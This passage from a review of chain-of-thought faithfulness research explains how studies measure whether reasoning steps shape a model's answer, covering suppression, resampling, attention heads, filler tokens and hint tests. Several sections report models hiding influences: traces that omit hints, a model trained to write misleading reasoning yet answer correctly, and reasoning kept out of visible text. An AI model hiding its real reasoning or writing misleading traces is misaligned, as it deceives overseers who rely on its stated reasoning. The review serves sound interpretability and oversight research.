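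### Early steps affect the next step, late steps affect the answer

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used suppression to find where in a trace the direct effects occur. The task was adding four- or six-digit numbers, so every correct intermediate result is known, including the carries. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each of three training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning. Dalton divided 202 traces into 5,598 steps, counting each heading, bullet point and sentence as a step.

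The table gives the average KL divergence per token, in nats, when Dalton hid a step.

| Effect of hiding a step | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the answer, step in the first four fifths of the trace | at most 0.052 | at most 0.096 | at most 0.107 |
| On the answer, step in the last fifth | 0.286 | 0.470 | 0.489 |
| On the very next step | 0.751 | 1.315 | 1.424 |
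| On steps 11 or more places later | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.022 |

Most of the direct effect on the answer comes from steps near the end of the trace, while steps mostly affect other steps close to them. Dalton suggests that an early step changes the next step, which changes a later one, and so on until the steps near the end determine the answer. If so, an early step may be essential even if it has almost no direct effect on the answer.

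The figures fit such a chain but don't establish it. Part of the effect on the next step may be on layout, such as whether "Tens:" follows "Units:", which need not carry any arithmetic forward. In every part of the trace, hiding a step slightly raised, on average, the probability of the answer the trace gave, so a large divergence at the answer doesn't mean that the model got worse.

Dalton also kept the block on while the model wrote its own continuation. The hidden step was one that used a carry, such as "2+4+1 (carry)". Hiding it changed the digit in that column only a little more often than hiding a random step, perhaps because the step before it usually states the carry as well. Dalton therefore hid both steps together and compared this with hiding two random steps. These are the shares of completely correct answers:

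| Training stage | Nothing hidden | Two random steps hidden | Both carry steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference training | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Hiding both carry steps did much more damage than hiding either kind of single step would suggest, but some of that damage was general disruption, because hiding both also changed digits in other columns and made the models less likely to finish normally. Even hiding two random steps lowered the final model's score by 14 points, so either those steps mattered too or the second assumption partly fails. The sample is also small. Dalton reports 51 problems, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests the figures come from fewer problems.

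### Receiver heads

Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, since the network calculates them anyway. However, a weight only shows how much of a token's value vector a head adds in, and later layers may not use it. Suppressing attention removes the connection, so measuring what changes can show a causal effect that attention weights can only suggest.

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads whose attention might indicate important sentences. For each head, they averaged the weights between tokens into weights between sentences. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from later sentences, excluding its nearest neighbours. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrated it on a few sentences.

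To find these heads, Bogdan and colleagues calculated the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. It would be about 98 if one sentence in a hundred received all the attention, and 1 if half the sentences received twice as much as the other half. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

The same heads tended to score highly on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between their scores on one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the correlation for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this similarity is not specific to receiver heads.

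Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks received the most attention through these heads, and calculations received very little. This matches the results for counterfactual importance, except that self-checks scored low on that measure.

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them and had the model attempt 32 MATH problems 16 times each. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. Accuracy was 64.1% with all 1,920 heads working. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Disabling 256 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 52.7% in the control. Disabling 512 lowered it to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% in the control, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

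This is modest evidence. The attention scores come from the top 16, 32 or 64 heads, depending on the analysis, but the effect becomes clear only when more than a quarter of all heads are disabled. The experiment also tests the heads rather than the sentences, and heads that the model needs for accurate reasoning could attend strongly to a sentence that has little influence on the answer.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences score lower because they share attention with more earlier text, but higher because they are closer on average to the sentences that follow them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this undermined their results, though their only correction for it was to leave out nearby sentences.

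*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) studies antidistillation, which aims to stop others from training models on a model's traces. It uses receiver heads to pick out important steps, treating the sentences with the highest attention scores as "thought anchors", Bogdan and colleagues' term for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace. This works only to the extent that attention scores agree with influence.

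### How far the methods agree

Because suppression relies on the two assumptions above, Bogdan and colleagues compared it with resampling, which does not rely on them. For each of their 20 traces, they ranked the links between sentences by each measure and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared both measures with attention from receiver heads, ranking sentences rather than links.

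| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all links | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

These correlations are weak. If the scores had a joint normal distribution, suppression and resampling would rank two links in the same order about 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.20 and about 62% at 0.34, compared with 50% by chance.

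Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Both points are fair. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a link can reach 7 percentage points. Many links are probably weaker than that, so noise would scramble their ranking even if the methods agreed perfectly. Suppression and resampling were also positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. The methods should agree more closely on nearby sentences, because there is less text between them to carry an indirect effect.

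But distance alone could produce this agreement. Dalton found that direct effects fall steeply with distance. If total effects do too, the two rankings will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Comparing only links of the same length would remove this problem.

The correlations suggest that the methods detect something in common, and their averages over many sentences may agree. But the correlations do not justify substituting one method for another to decide whether a particular sentence matters. This is a problem for *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which chooses thought anchors by attention alone. A low correlation would not prove that suppression has failed, because even a perfect measure of direct effects should disagree with a measure of total effects wherever a step acts through later steps.

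### Blocking a path through the mathematics

Saha and colleagues suppress mathematical expressions in a trace rather than whole sentences. They had OpenAI's o3 solve 1,671 problems from GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME and kept only correct solutions. A program then started at the answer and worked back to the question, linking any two expressions that shared a component. In the ticket trace, it would link "20 ÷ 5 = 4" to "2 × 4 = 8" because both contain a 4, and "4 + 8 = 12" to the answer.

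Under this rule, the average AIME graph has about 51 expressions and 567 links, out of 1,275 possible pairs. Each later expression is unlikely to be derived from that many earlier ones, so a link often means only that the same number or symbol appears in both.

In the path suppression test, Saha and colleagues hid the expressions along each of the longest paths from question to answer, one path at a time, while leaving the question visible. They then ran fifteen open-weight models on the traces. Hiding a path significantly increased the entropy of the models' probabilities for the first token of the answer, meaning the models were less certain of it. On GSM8K, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

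The tiny p-values show that hiding a path has an effect, but not that hiding an equal number of other tokens would have a smaller one, because Saha and colleagues compared the blocked runs only with unblocked runs. In another experiment, they found that models usually gave tokens on these paths higher probabilities than tokens on random paths. The graph's construction also makes a large effect likely. The last expression on a path usually contains the answer, so hiding the path removes a place where the model could simply read it. *The Last Word Often Wins* raises the same concern about finished traces.

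Saha and colleagues also hid either all the mathematical expressions in the graph or everything in the trace except those expressions. The table shows how often the first token of the answer changed, averaged over the 15 models.

| Hidden | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical expressions | 70.9% | 38% | 32% |
| Everything else | 10.3% | 29% | 30% |

On school-level problems, the models depended on the expressions far more than on the surrounding words. On the harder problems, the difference was small and mostly not significant for individual models. Saha and colleagues suggest that the words in the harder problems' traces express more of the logic, such as which condition a result depends on. All the traces came from o3, so the results describe how models use another model's solution, which may differ from how they use their own.

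### One trace under all three methods

Bogdan and colleagues applied all three methods to the trace mentioned earlier, in which the model works out how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 needs. The trace has this outline:

| Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | Multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20 |
| 12 | Decides to check, by converting the number or looking for a leading zero |
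| 13–19 | Chooses to convert to decimal and writes out the formula |
| 20–33 | Calculates 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Works out that 419,430 needs 19 bits |
| 42–45 | Notices that 19 and 20 disagree |
| 46–63 | Repeats both calculations and gets the same results |
| 64–66 | Asks why they differ and suggests that leading zeros don't count |

The model is still asking "which is correct?" at sentence 71, but from sentence 74 onwards all its rollouts reach 19.

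Resampling gives sentence 13 the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in its place when resampled. Two led to the correct answer, and one of those also proposed converting to decimal. The other three led to wrong answers. One of these three, "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110", contains the zero that the model had overlooked, so having the relevant fact in the text was not enough to produce the correct answer.

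Receiver heads divide the trace into stages. The sentences that get the most attention tend to begin a calculation or state its result, and Bogdan and colleagues built their summary of the trace around them. The outline above broadly follows their summary. The divisions are sensible, but a person could have made much the same ones from the text alone, so they add little evidence that the attention scores measure influence.

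Suppression shows links between distant sentences. Hiding sentence 12, the decision to check, markedly affects sentence 43, which restates the 19, and sentence 66, which explains the difference. Hiding sentence 43 affects sentence 65, a question about why the answers differ. A second group of links starts at sentence 32, the last step in calculating 419,430. These links lead to sentence 46, the decision to check the work, and sentence 59, which confirms the result. Bogdan and colleagues describe these patterns as a tentative "circuit" for self-correction.

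None of the links they single out involves sentence 13, the most important sentence as measured by resampling. The two results are compatible because sentence 13 sent the model towards the decimal conversion, but once that conversion is in the text, later sentences can use its results without referring back to sentence 13.

The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 is harder to interpret. Sentence 66 begins "Ah, perhaps", as if the idea were new, but the model had mentioned a leading zero in sentence 12, though not in between. Hiding sentence 12 removes that mention, so the link could mean that the earlier idea helped the model explain its mistake, or only that the earlier mention made the phrase easier to predict. Bogdan and colleagues also picked these links from about 2,700 possible pairs among the first 74 sentences, and in a set that large some strong links may look meaningful by chance.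 Resampling could show whether the model still finds the explanation in rollouts where it never wrote sentence 12.

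## Whether an effect on the answer shows that the model used what the step says

Resampling a step, altering it or blocking attention to it all give a number for how much the step matters. To get from that number to the claim that the model used the step's reasoning, we need an argument with five parts:

1. Adding the step shifts the distribution of answers.
2. The model's next token depends only on the text so far and on independent random draws, so seeing the model write a step is equivalent to putting the step there ourselves.
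3. The string of words therefore caused the shift.
4. The string had its effect through what it says.
5. The model therefore used the reasoning in the step.

For resampling, the argument is sound up to the causal claim in line 3. But a step can change the answer even if the model doesn't use what it says, so line 4 needs separate evidence.

### Conditioning and intervening

One objection to resampling is that it finds only correlations, because the experimenter just observes what the model writes and compares the answers. This would be a serious objection if the subjects were people. Students who write "let me check" may get better marks because they are more careful, in which case making a careless student write it might change nothing. In Pearl's notation, P(answer | step) is the probability of an answer when we observe the step, and P(answer | do(step)) is the probability when we insert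 the step ourselves.

The objection is right about comparisons between unrelated traces. Suppose that in half of all traces on the counting problem, where the correct answer is 60, the model identifies early on that some numbers belong to both groups. Of these traces, 90% reach 60 and 80% contain the sentence "Let me double-check." Of the other half, 20% reach 60 and 20% contain the sentence. Even if the sentence has no effect on the answer, 76% of traces that contain it will reach 60, compared with only 34% of traces without it.

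Resampling avoids this problem because every rollout starts from the same text. A hidden intention to be careful could still link the step to the answer in a person, but a language model has nowhere to keep such an intention except in the text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

S_{k+1} = S_k followed by M(S_k),

where S_k is the text after k tokens and M is the network together with its random draw. In practice, the network stores the hidden states of earlier tokens to save time, but it would compute exactly the same states again from the text. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, adding one word at a time, and whose memory resets every ten seconds.

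The equivalence in line 2 follows from this. Once we fix the earlier text, whether the model writes the step depends only on the random draws made during the step. The answer then depends only on the text, including the step, and on the draws made afterwards. The later draws are independent of the earlier ones, so the fact that the model wrote the step tells us nothing about them. Therefore

P(answer | earlier text, step) = P(answer | earlier text, do(step)).

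A model gives the same distribution of answers after the same tokens, whether it wrote them or an experimenter pasted them in. This holds even for sentences the model would almost never write. The effects of on-policy text (sampled from the model) and off-policy text (written or edited by someone else) are both real, and the dispute is about which are worth measuring.

The argument assumes that everything the model carries forward from one step to the next is in the text. Levy and colleagues mention research on models that store their state as vectors instead of words, and for those models fixing the text would not be enough.

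### Two weak points in the comparison

There are two weaknesses in what resampling compares. Both follow from how the scores are defined rather than from experiments, so the examples below are invented.

The baseline is a mixture of everything else the model might have said. If w(s′) is the model's probability of writing alternative s′, given that it doesn't write the original step, the baseline probability of answer a is

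Σ w(s′) × P(a | s′).

Suppose that 85% of rollouts reach 60 after the model plans to avoid double counting. When it writes something else, it either decides to count the numbers in neither group, which leads to 60 in 90% of rollouts, or adds 50 and 20 straight away, which leads to 60 in 10%. If these alternatives are equally likely, the baseline is 50% and the plan adds 35 percentage points. If the model chooses the first alternative 90% of the time, the baseline is 82% and the plan adds only 3 points, even though 85% of rollouts still reach 60 after the plan.

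A mixture of alternatives can even hide an effect completely. Suppose half the rollouts after a step reach 60 and half reach 70, and the step has two equally likely alternatives, one always leading to 60 and the other always to 70. The baseline is then also half and half, so the KL divergence is zero, although replacing the step with either alternative would make all the rollouts reach the same answer.

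The other weakness is the filter in counterfactual++ importance, which discards every rollout in which the step's content returns. As noted earlier, this can remove mostly successful rollouts. It can also remove mostly failed ones, because a model may return to an idea when its solution is going badly.

A sentence with no effect can seem important if the experimenter discards rollouts in which the model later writes something similar. Suppose 65% of rollouts reach 60 with or without the sentence "Wait, I should recount". In half the rollouts without it, the model's reasoning later becomes confused and it writes something similar. Of these, 40% reach 60, compared with 90% of the rest. If the experimenter discards the confused rollouts, the comparison is between 90% without the sentence and 65% with it, which gives the sentence a score of 0.17 nats.

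Macar and colleagues mostly avoid both biases by resampling from the point where the content returns, but their score still excludes rollouts that reach the maximum number of resampling rounds. If 10 of 50 muddled rollouts reach that limit, the success rate among the remaining 90 rollouts is about 68%, which is still slightly too high. This bias should be largest for content that is hard to remove, such as critical planning statements, which Macar and colleagues found resist removal.

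### Separating what a string says from its other properties

A sentence's meaning, length, position, tone or opening word could affect the answer. To show that the meaning was responsible, the experimenter has to change it while keeping the other properties as similar as possible.

Eftekharizadeh's test with scrambled labels, described earlier, did this for hidden states. The general rule is to subtract the effect of a matched control:

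specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of a control without the information.

We can apply the same idea to a written step. Suppose that when "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" is changed to "50 + 20 − 10 = 50", the share of rollouts that reach 60 falls by 40 percentage points. If rewording the sum without changing its meaning lowers the share by 35 points, then at most 5 points of the original drop are evidence that the model used what the step says. The paraphrase tests described earlier measure the effect of rewording.

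A failed control doesn't prove that the model ignored the content, because the model might use the information in a way that the experiment did not detect. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that use is "not established".

### When the opening word makes the difference

An effect attributed to a whole sentence may come from its first word, as in this invented example. The model has just written 70 as the total in the counting problem. It begins the next sentence with "So" in 60% of rollouts, and 5% of those reach the answer 60. It begins with "Wait" in the other 40%, and 80% of those reach 60. Before the model writes this sentence, its chance of reaching 60 is therefore 35%.

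This time, the model samples "Wait" and writes "Wait, zero is a whole number, but the range starts at 1." The remark is true but irrelevant, and the model then has an 80% chance of reaching 60. The sentence has an advantage of 0.45, all of which came from the word "Wait" rather than from the remark about zero.

Measuring the probability after every token, much as the experiments on forking tokens did, would show the jump at "Wait". The words after the jump may still matter, however. If the first word were "Subtract" and the model always continued with "the ten numbers counted twice", the jump would also come at the first word, although the model might need the words that follow. To test whether the later words matter, the experimenter would have to keep the first word and change the rest. If the success rate stays at 80% after "Wait" despite these changes, the remark about zero was not responsible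 for the jump, though the model may still have used the doubt that "Wait" expresses.

Training can also give such a word a function that a reader would not expect. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing a trace that would mislead the original model. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then reason badly to a wrong conclusion, but it still gave the right answer. According to Baherwani and colleagues, the trained model used the word to retrieve its first answer, whereas a reader would take it as the start of a correction.

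### Filler tokens that raise accuracy

Baherwani and colleagues experimented mostly with filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem. They tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The main comparison used the same filler for every problem, the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. Each prompt also included ten solved examples, which contained the same filler when the test used it.

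The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, on 1,000 problems per task. The standard error of each figure is at most about 1.6 points.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
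| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from strings of dots in 2023, so this ability may be new. It also varies a lot between models. But for Opus 4.5, deleting the filler would lower accuracy by 10 or 11 points, so the filler would appear important in a deletion test.

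Discarding some outputs after an intervention can substantially change the measured effect, and this may account for part of one of the larger reported gains. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but the experimenters discarded the roughly 90% of its outputs in which it wrote out its reasoning, which may have left mainly the easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent visible reasoning by writing the beginning of the answer themselves. Its arithmetic accuracy was then 57 to 58%, compared with 67% when they allowed visible reasoning and discarded the outputs that contained it. The selection alone may therefore have added about 10 points.

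It isn't clear how filler helps. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication from 71.8% to 80.7%, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy only to 73.4%. That would make sense if the model used the extra tokens to work on the problem. But in a test without solved examples, filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy still reached 60.7% when the filler tokens could not attend to anything before them, so the model could not have used them to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead change the positions of later tokens or how the model distributes its attention.

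Filler can also have a large effect by changing how the model responds. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler, 92.1% with Fibonacci numbers and 0% with a list of animals. The animal names made it stop using the short answer format and write very long outputs. The deletion test would therefore rate the list as extremely important.

Filler can also help with a task that does not appear in the output. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall.

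In another experiment, where the text looked like ordinary reasoning, the researchers trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one output and penalised it for writing anything relevant to the second question while reasoning about the first. It answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting the reasoning about the first question lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy, so the model needed some text in that position but not the reasoning itself.

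One reason to test whether a step's content matters by resampling or slightly altering the step, rather than deleting it, is that both methods leave text of roughly similar length in place. Most of the effect of merely having text there should then cancel out. Neither method fully controls for tone or for the opening word.

### Tokens as stored state

Levy and colleagues propose thinking of reasoning tokens as state, the information a process stores so that it can continue. They argue that state can be essential to a calculation without explaining it. Their example is the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on). To get the next number, one multiplies the first earlier number by the last, the second by the second-to-last, and so on through the whole list, then adds the products. For example, 14 = 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1.

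Suppose a program writes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) one at a time, calculating each new number from all the earlier ones. If we change the 5 to a 6, it will write 16 instead of 14 and then 48 instead of 42. The 5 is clearly important, and the program uses it as a 5. But the list doesn't show how the program calculated each number. A different program could even calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second.

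Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that adds 10 to everything it writes. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtracts 10 before each calculation and before reporting the answer. If we change the 15 to a 16, the reported answer again changes from 42 to 48. An alteration test gives the same result for both programs, although someone who read the second list literally would misunderstand every number in it. So even an effect that depends on the exact content of a step doesn't prove that the model uses that content the way we read it.

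The example also shows a gap between lines 4 and 5 of the argument. A model can use the result stated in a step without having used the reasoning the step gives for it, as in the ticket problem, where the model presents a guess as the result of a division.

Levy and colleagues' examples support the conclusion that text can store state without being a faithful explanation. This is weaker than the claim they treat as established, that the text is not a faithful explanation. A list of Catalan numbers contains only results, but "20 ÷ 5 = 4" also includes an operation, which the model may have performed. Levy and colleagues also suggest that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary senses, since an elaborate code would take extra computation. Lanham and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing barely changed accuracy fits this idea, although they tested a much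 older model.

### Measuring dependence that the stated support does not explain

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) try to measure how much a model relies on earlier steps that it should not need. They first have another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, draw a graph of the trace. For each step, it picks a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, imply it, called the step's supporting steps.

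They then calculate the model's probabilities for each token of the step in three contexts: with all the earlier steps, with only the supporting steps, and with only the question. All three also include whatever the model has already written of the current step. This gives two divergences:

D1 = KL( all earlier steps ‖ supporting steps only )

D2 = KL( supporting steps only ‖ question only )

unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2).

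D1 is the dependence that the supporting steps don't explain, and D2 is the dependence that they do. Liu and colleagues score a step by summing both quantities over its tokens, and score the whole trace by summing them over all the steps and the answer.

The answer to the ticket problem, 12, follows from step 3 alone. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.98 with the full trace, 0.95 with only step 3, and 0.60 with only the question, and gives the remaining probability to 15 in each case. Then D1 is 0.012 and D2 is 0.333, so the unfaithfulness of the answer is 3.5%.

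To check the score, Liu and colleagues gave models private information and told them not to mention it. In one condition, the prompt said that an expert endorsed the answer the model had originally given. In another, it contained an outline of the model's original solution. They expected the endorsement to make the answer less faithful and the outline to make the whole trace less faithful. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B, as percentages:

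| Questions | Score | No private information | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

The scores changed as the researchers expected, though the outline made little difference on the two sets of mathematical problems. In a third condition, an expert called the original answer wrong, and the researchers looked at cases where the model then changed its answer. They report that both scores rose, but on MATH the score for the whole trace rose only from 21.6% to 21.7%, with standard errors of about 3 points. The rise was much clearer for Ministral-3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the answer score went from 15% to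 33% and the whole-trace score from 22% to 32%.

These checks are less direct than they look, because private information in the prompt is not one of the earlier steps. It could raise the unfaithfulness score just by making the answer easier to predict from the prompt. Suppose a hint in the ticket problem raises the probability of 12 given the prompt alone from 0.60 to 0.90 and changes nothing else. D2 then falls to 0.017, D1 stays the same, and the score rises from 3.5% to 42%, even though the model relies no more on unsupported steps than before.

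### What the scores show and how they depend on the graph

Models tended to be less certain of answers with higher unfaithfulness scores. The correlation between the score and the entropy of the model's predictions ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Part of this correlation may come from how the score is defined. If a model is almost certain of the answer both with the full trace and with only the supporting steps, the two distributions are nearly identical, so D1 must be small. Neither the answer score nor the whole-trace score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct, so a trace can get a good score and still lead to a wrong answer.

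Liu and colleagues also used the graph to find steps that do not lead to the answer. When they removed all of these steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. They then tried to train Qwen3-4B to depend less on unsupported steps. This training raised its whole-trace score on MATH from 17.3% to 19.7%. Ordinary training on correct answers raised it to 19.8%, and combining their method with the removal of unnecessary steps raised it to 18.3%.

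This analysis depends on having the right graph. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, the links in any two of the graphs overlapped by 87 to 91% on average. The whole-trace scores on MATH were also similar, at 19.2, 19.8 and 20.9%. This shows that the three models read the traces in much the same way, but they could still share the same mistakes, especially as they all received the same instructions.

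A trace may also have more than one correct graph. Suppose it calculates 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 and then confirms the result with 100 − 40 = 60. Either step is enough to support the answer, so a smallest set of supporting steps contains only one of them. If the graph includes the first calculation but the model relies on the second, this is scored as unfaithful, even though the trace states both.

The model normally continues from a complete trace, so when steps are removed, some of D1 may reflect its reaction to missing text, such as a symbol that it defined in a deleted step. Layout also affects the scores. Most of the experiments required numbered steps with a stated goal, some reasoning and a result. When Liu and colleagues let Qwen3-30B write freely on MATH, its answer score rose from about 3% to 9%, and its whole-trace score from about 18% to 28%.

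The score comes closest to testing whether the links stated in a trace are the ones the model relies on. Even a perfect graph would not show that the model used the content of the supporting steps, because D2 includes any effect of having those steps in the context. It also would not show whether the steps are true reports. For example, a trace built on that guessed ticket price could get a very low unfaithfulness score, because its later steps depend on exactly the steps that support them.

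## Influential steps in reasoning that leaves out the real cause

In the ticket problem, a friend's wrong total led the model to write a wrong price, and the later steps built on that price. Those steps affected the answer, but the trace didn't mention the friend's total. Researchers create the same situation on purpose by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the answer and the trace never mentions it, the trace has omitted at least one cause of the answer.

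### How the hint test works

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. Barez and colleagues describe one version, which reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint.

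Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds on twelve open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answers a question without a hint, then again with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the test counts it as influenced. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint:

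disclosure rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

If a hint changes 100 answers and 70 of the traces acknowledge it, the rate is 70%.

The test treats every such change as caused by the hint. But Young ran each version of a question only once, and there were only three other options, so some answers may have changed to the hinted one by chance. In those cases the trace had no influence from the hint to disclose, so the measured disclosure rate is probably too low.

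### How often models disclose a hint

The table shows Young's results for the five hints that consist of text. Both columns of percentages describe the same 10,276 influenced answers.

| Hint | What the prompt says | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
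| Metadata | A tag gives this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), explains the gap. The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, while the Claude judge checks for signs that the hint served as a reason for the answer. A trace containing "The professor thinks B, but let me check" passes the keyword search but may fail the Claude judge. For the professor hint, 883 traces passed only the keyword search, and two passed only the Claude judge.

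According to the Claude judge, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. *Lie to Me* states that the ranking of models is stable across methods, but the companion paper contradicts this, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first by one method and seventh by the other.

Chen and colleagues reported disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young reported 74.8% or 94.8% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the judging method, but used more explicit hints and possibly a newer version of the model. Because the studies differ in these ways, it is hard to say whether models have become more open.

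Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested eleven models in December 2025 and found a much lower figure. The models acknowledged hints only 20.7% of the time. This rate covers all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes from this that the models had deliberately left the hint out, but the hint was still in the conversation when they were asked, so they could have first noticed it then.

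Telling the models to look for hints and report them raised acknowledgment to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of prompts that had none. Some of these false reports may come from Mehta's keyword search, which included "hint" and "notice" and so would count "I notice no hints" as acknowledging one.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter standard, under which the trace has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Their prompts reveal something about the user, such as liberal or conservative politics, either in the user's message or in what a tool returns. The information is either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer, for example from emails. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77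 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer it. Most hint tests put an explicit hint in the user's message, where the models in these experiments stated the decision most often.

A disclosure rate also doesn't show how much hidden influence there is, because that depends on how often the model follows the hint. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate).

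A model that follows half of all cues and discloses the cue in 80% of those cases has hidden influence in 10% of its answers. A model that discloses the cue in only 40% of cases but follows just 10% of cues has hidden influence in 6% of its answers.

Training can make a model rely more on hints without making it disclose them more often. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic with reinforcement learning and given hints that were right 75% of the time. As training went on, it followed wrong hints more often but still seldom mentioned them.

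### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

Suppose a hint has changed an answer and the trace doesn't mention it. Are the written steps then just for show, or do they help produce the hinted answer? Macar and colleagues tested this by moving parts of such traces into prompts without the hint. The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the questions came from the MMLU exams, and a typical hint was "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The hints all favoured wrong answers. The procedure was as follows:

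1. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The experimenters kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points.
2. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.
3. They cut this trace after its first i sentences and placed those sentences after the same question, now without the hint. They did this for every i from 1 to the end of the trace.
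4. They sampled 100 rollouts from each of these points and recorded the answers.

This gives a curve,

h(i) = P(hinted answer | question without the hint, first i sentences of the trace).

The hint is no longer in the prompt, so if h(i) is higher than the model's normal rate for that answer, the sentences must have raised it.

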